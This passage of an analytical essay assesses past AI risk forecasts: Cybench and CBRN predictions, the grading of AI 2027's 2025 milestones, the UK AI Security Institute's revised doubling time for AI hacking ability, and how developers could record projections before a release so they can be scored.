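Most of these predictions were fairly good. The largest error was on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyber models. A developer that planned its safeguards around the median prediction would have expected a much weaker model than the one that arrived. Some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought developers would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

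Most of the forecasters followed the newsletter or social media account of AI Digest, which ran the survey. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so general scepticism about AI cannot explain the errors on Cybench.

The median forecaster in the survey also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would rate one of its own models High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create such threats. The novice trial makes this conclusion less certain, and OpenAI may have given the rating as a precaution.

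A prediction about a developer's threshold can be tested only if the developer keeps that threshold. Forecasters also gave a 40 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but the company removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so the question could not be scored.

### Grading the speed of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI could reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true but gives people specific hypotheses to discuss. *AI 2027* is therefore a scenario, though its overall timing was close to the lead author's median forecast when writing began.

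The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 portion of its AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it calculated how fast actual progress had been relative to the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published, and the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value by October, so the increase took about six months instead of two, or about a third of the predicted pace. But revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

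The authors put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They averaged the results within categories, such as revenue or computing power, and then across them. If every prediction counted equally, the mean would be 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative about the overall pace. This is reasonable, but the choice changes the result considerably, so it would be more convincing if they had announced the method along with the predictions.

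Two of the other grades show why a prediction's starting point matters. One concerns the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a person. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace in the originally published graph, which contained an error, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the 2025 model.

The other prediction concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Progress was behind the prediction mainly because the AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. It had made the original estimate before METR published a trial in which software developers took longer when allowed to use AI tools. Its estimate for late 2025 is now about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

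The forecasters graded their own predictions, and for only one year, but they published a spreadsheet that others can check. Later evidence is mixed. In August 2026, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* predicted advanced AI slightly sooner than their previous update had. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argued that AI does much worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than the story or extrapolations from METR's tests suggest, and that the gap is growing. Both can be partly right, since models may improve quickly on well-defined tests and more slowly on messy work. For a release decision, progress on the work attackers would do matters more than progress on either.

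Even a perfect grade for speed would not show that the story is right about how AI leads to harm.

### Britain's revised estimate of progress in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

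If task length doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) in a year. Tasks become 2.8 times as long under the November estimate of 8 months, and 5.9 times as long under the February estimate of 4.7 months. A developer that planned its safeguards around the November estimate would therefore have expected less than half as much progress over a year as the February estimate implied.

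AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on individual models. When it left out any one of them, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months. This was evidence that no single model had distorted the trend, but not that future models would follow it. Estimates also depend on the period measured. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

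The tests are also becoming too easy. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model can process per task so that it can still compare models, but this limit understates what the newest ones can do. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction and does not show how models would perform against real systems with active defences.

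Developers can still use such trends to decide when to test again. It makes sense to plan for the faster of the plausible trends, because testing too late could leave a dangerous ability undiscovered, while testing too early wastes only some staff time and computing power.

### Why harm is harder to score than ability

Safeguards can prevent the harm that a risk model projects. Suppose AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and developers and DNA suppliers then adopted the safeguards in FRI's survey. If no epidemic followed, people who had put the risk without safeguards at 1.25 per cent and people who had considered it imaginary could both claim to be right. A developer can partly address this problem by projecting the harm with and without safeguards, and by testing the AI model without safeguards in a controlled setting, as the novice trial did.

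Severe harms are also rare. If one person puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent, ten years without an epidemic favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only

(0.997 ÷ 0.985)¹⁰ ≈ 1.13

It would take about 200 years without an epidemic to reject an annual risk of 1.5 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by five to one, but it might be unrelated to AI. Modellers therefore have to check their models against more frequent events that precede a disaster, such as attempts and failed attacks.

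For more common harms, the main difficulty is under-reporting, which can make failing safeguards appear effective. Investigators also have to establish whether the attackers used AI and, if so, which model.

The world may change before enough data arrives to check a forecast. New variants made pandemic projections irrelevant after an average of 22 weeks, and an AI developer may replace a model just as quickly. Losses in the following year would then reflect several models and whatever defenders did in that time.

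Nobody outside a company can score projections it has not published. Developers may have good reasons to keep them private, since attackers could learn from a detailed model, and a projection that proves too low could be used against the company in court. But if companies publish only the projections that turned out well, readers will trust the method too much. Common standards would help, but Ziosi and colleagues note that existing standards for managing AI risk mainly address systems built for narrow purposes, so two developers could record their assumptions in ways that can't be compared.

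### What a fair test would record before release

In the novice trial, Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the participants started and their analysis plan before they learned who had used AI, so they could not choose a more flattering outcome afterwards. A developer could prepare a release stage in a similar way. The entries below are for the invented model that finds software flaws. Incidents again means confirmed attempts to use the model in an attack.

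| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The access and safeguards assumed | 10,000 accounts, with attack code available only to customers who prove that they own the software |
| A range for each quantity in each scenario | 0 to 4 incidents a month in Scenario A, where the safeguards hold, and 2 to 10 in Scenario C, where they widely fail |
| The share of incidents the developer expects to find | Half, which it will check by examining a random sample of activity that looked harmless |
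| A simple prediction for comparison | The number of incidents stays the same as in the previous stage |
| Events that end the comparison early | A competitor publishes the weights of a similar model |
| Who scores the projection, and when | An outside evaluator, three months after the stage ends, to allow for late reports |

The ranges in the example overlap, so a month with three incidents would fit both scenarios. The developer should check for such overlap before the stage begins, because it may need to run the stage longer or admit more users to tell the scenarios apart. It can also agree with the evaluator on a score that penalizes wide ranges, like the one the US pandemic modellers used.

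The simple prediction matters because a complicated model can look accurate when little is changing. If incidents stay at two a month, a model that projects two does no better than copying last month's figure. A scenario model is more valuable if it also predicts changes, such as how many more incidents will follow when the developer opens a new function. The evaluator should score the assumptions separately from the total, because errors in them can cancel out, as they did in England's March 2021 projection.

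None of this requires the developer to publish instructions for an attack. Before release, the developer can give the evaluator the full projection and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. When the stage ends, the evaluator can publish the scores and withhold the dangerous details, and outsiders can still check that the file is unchanged.
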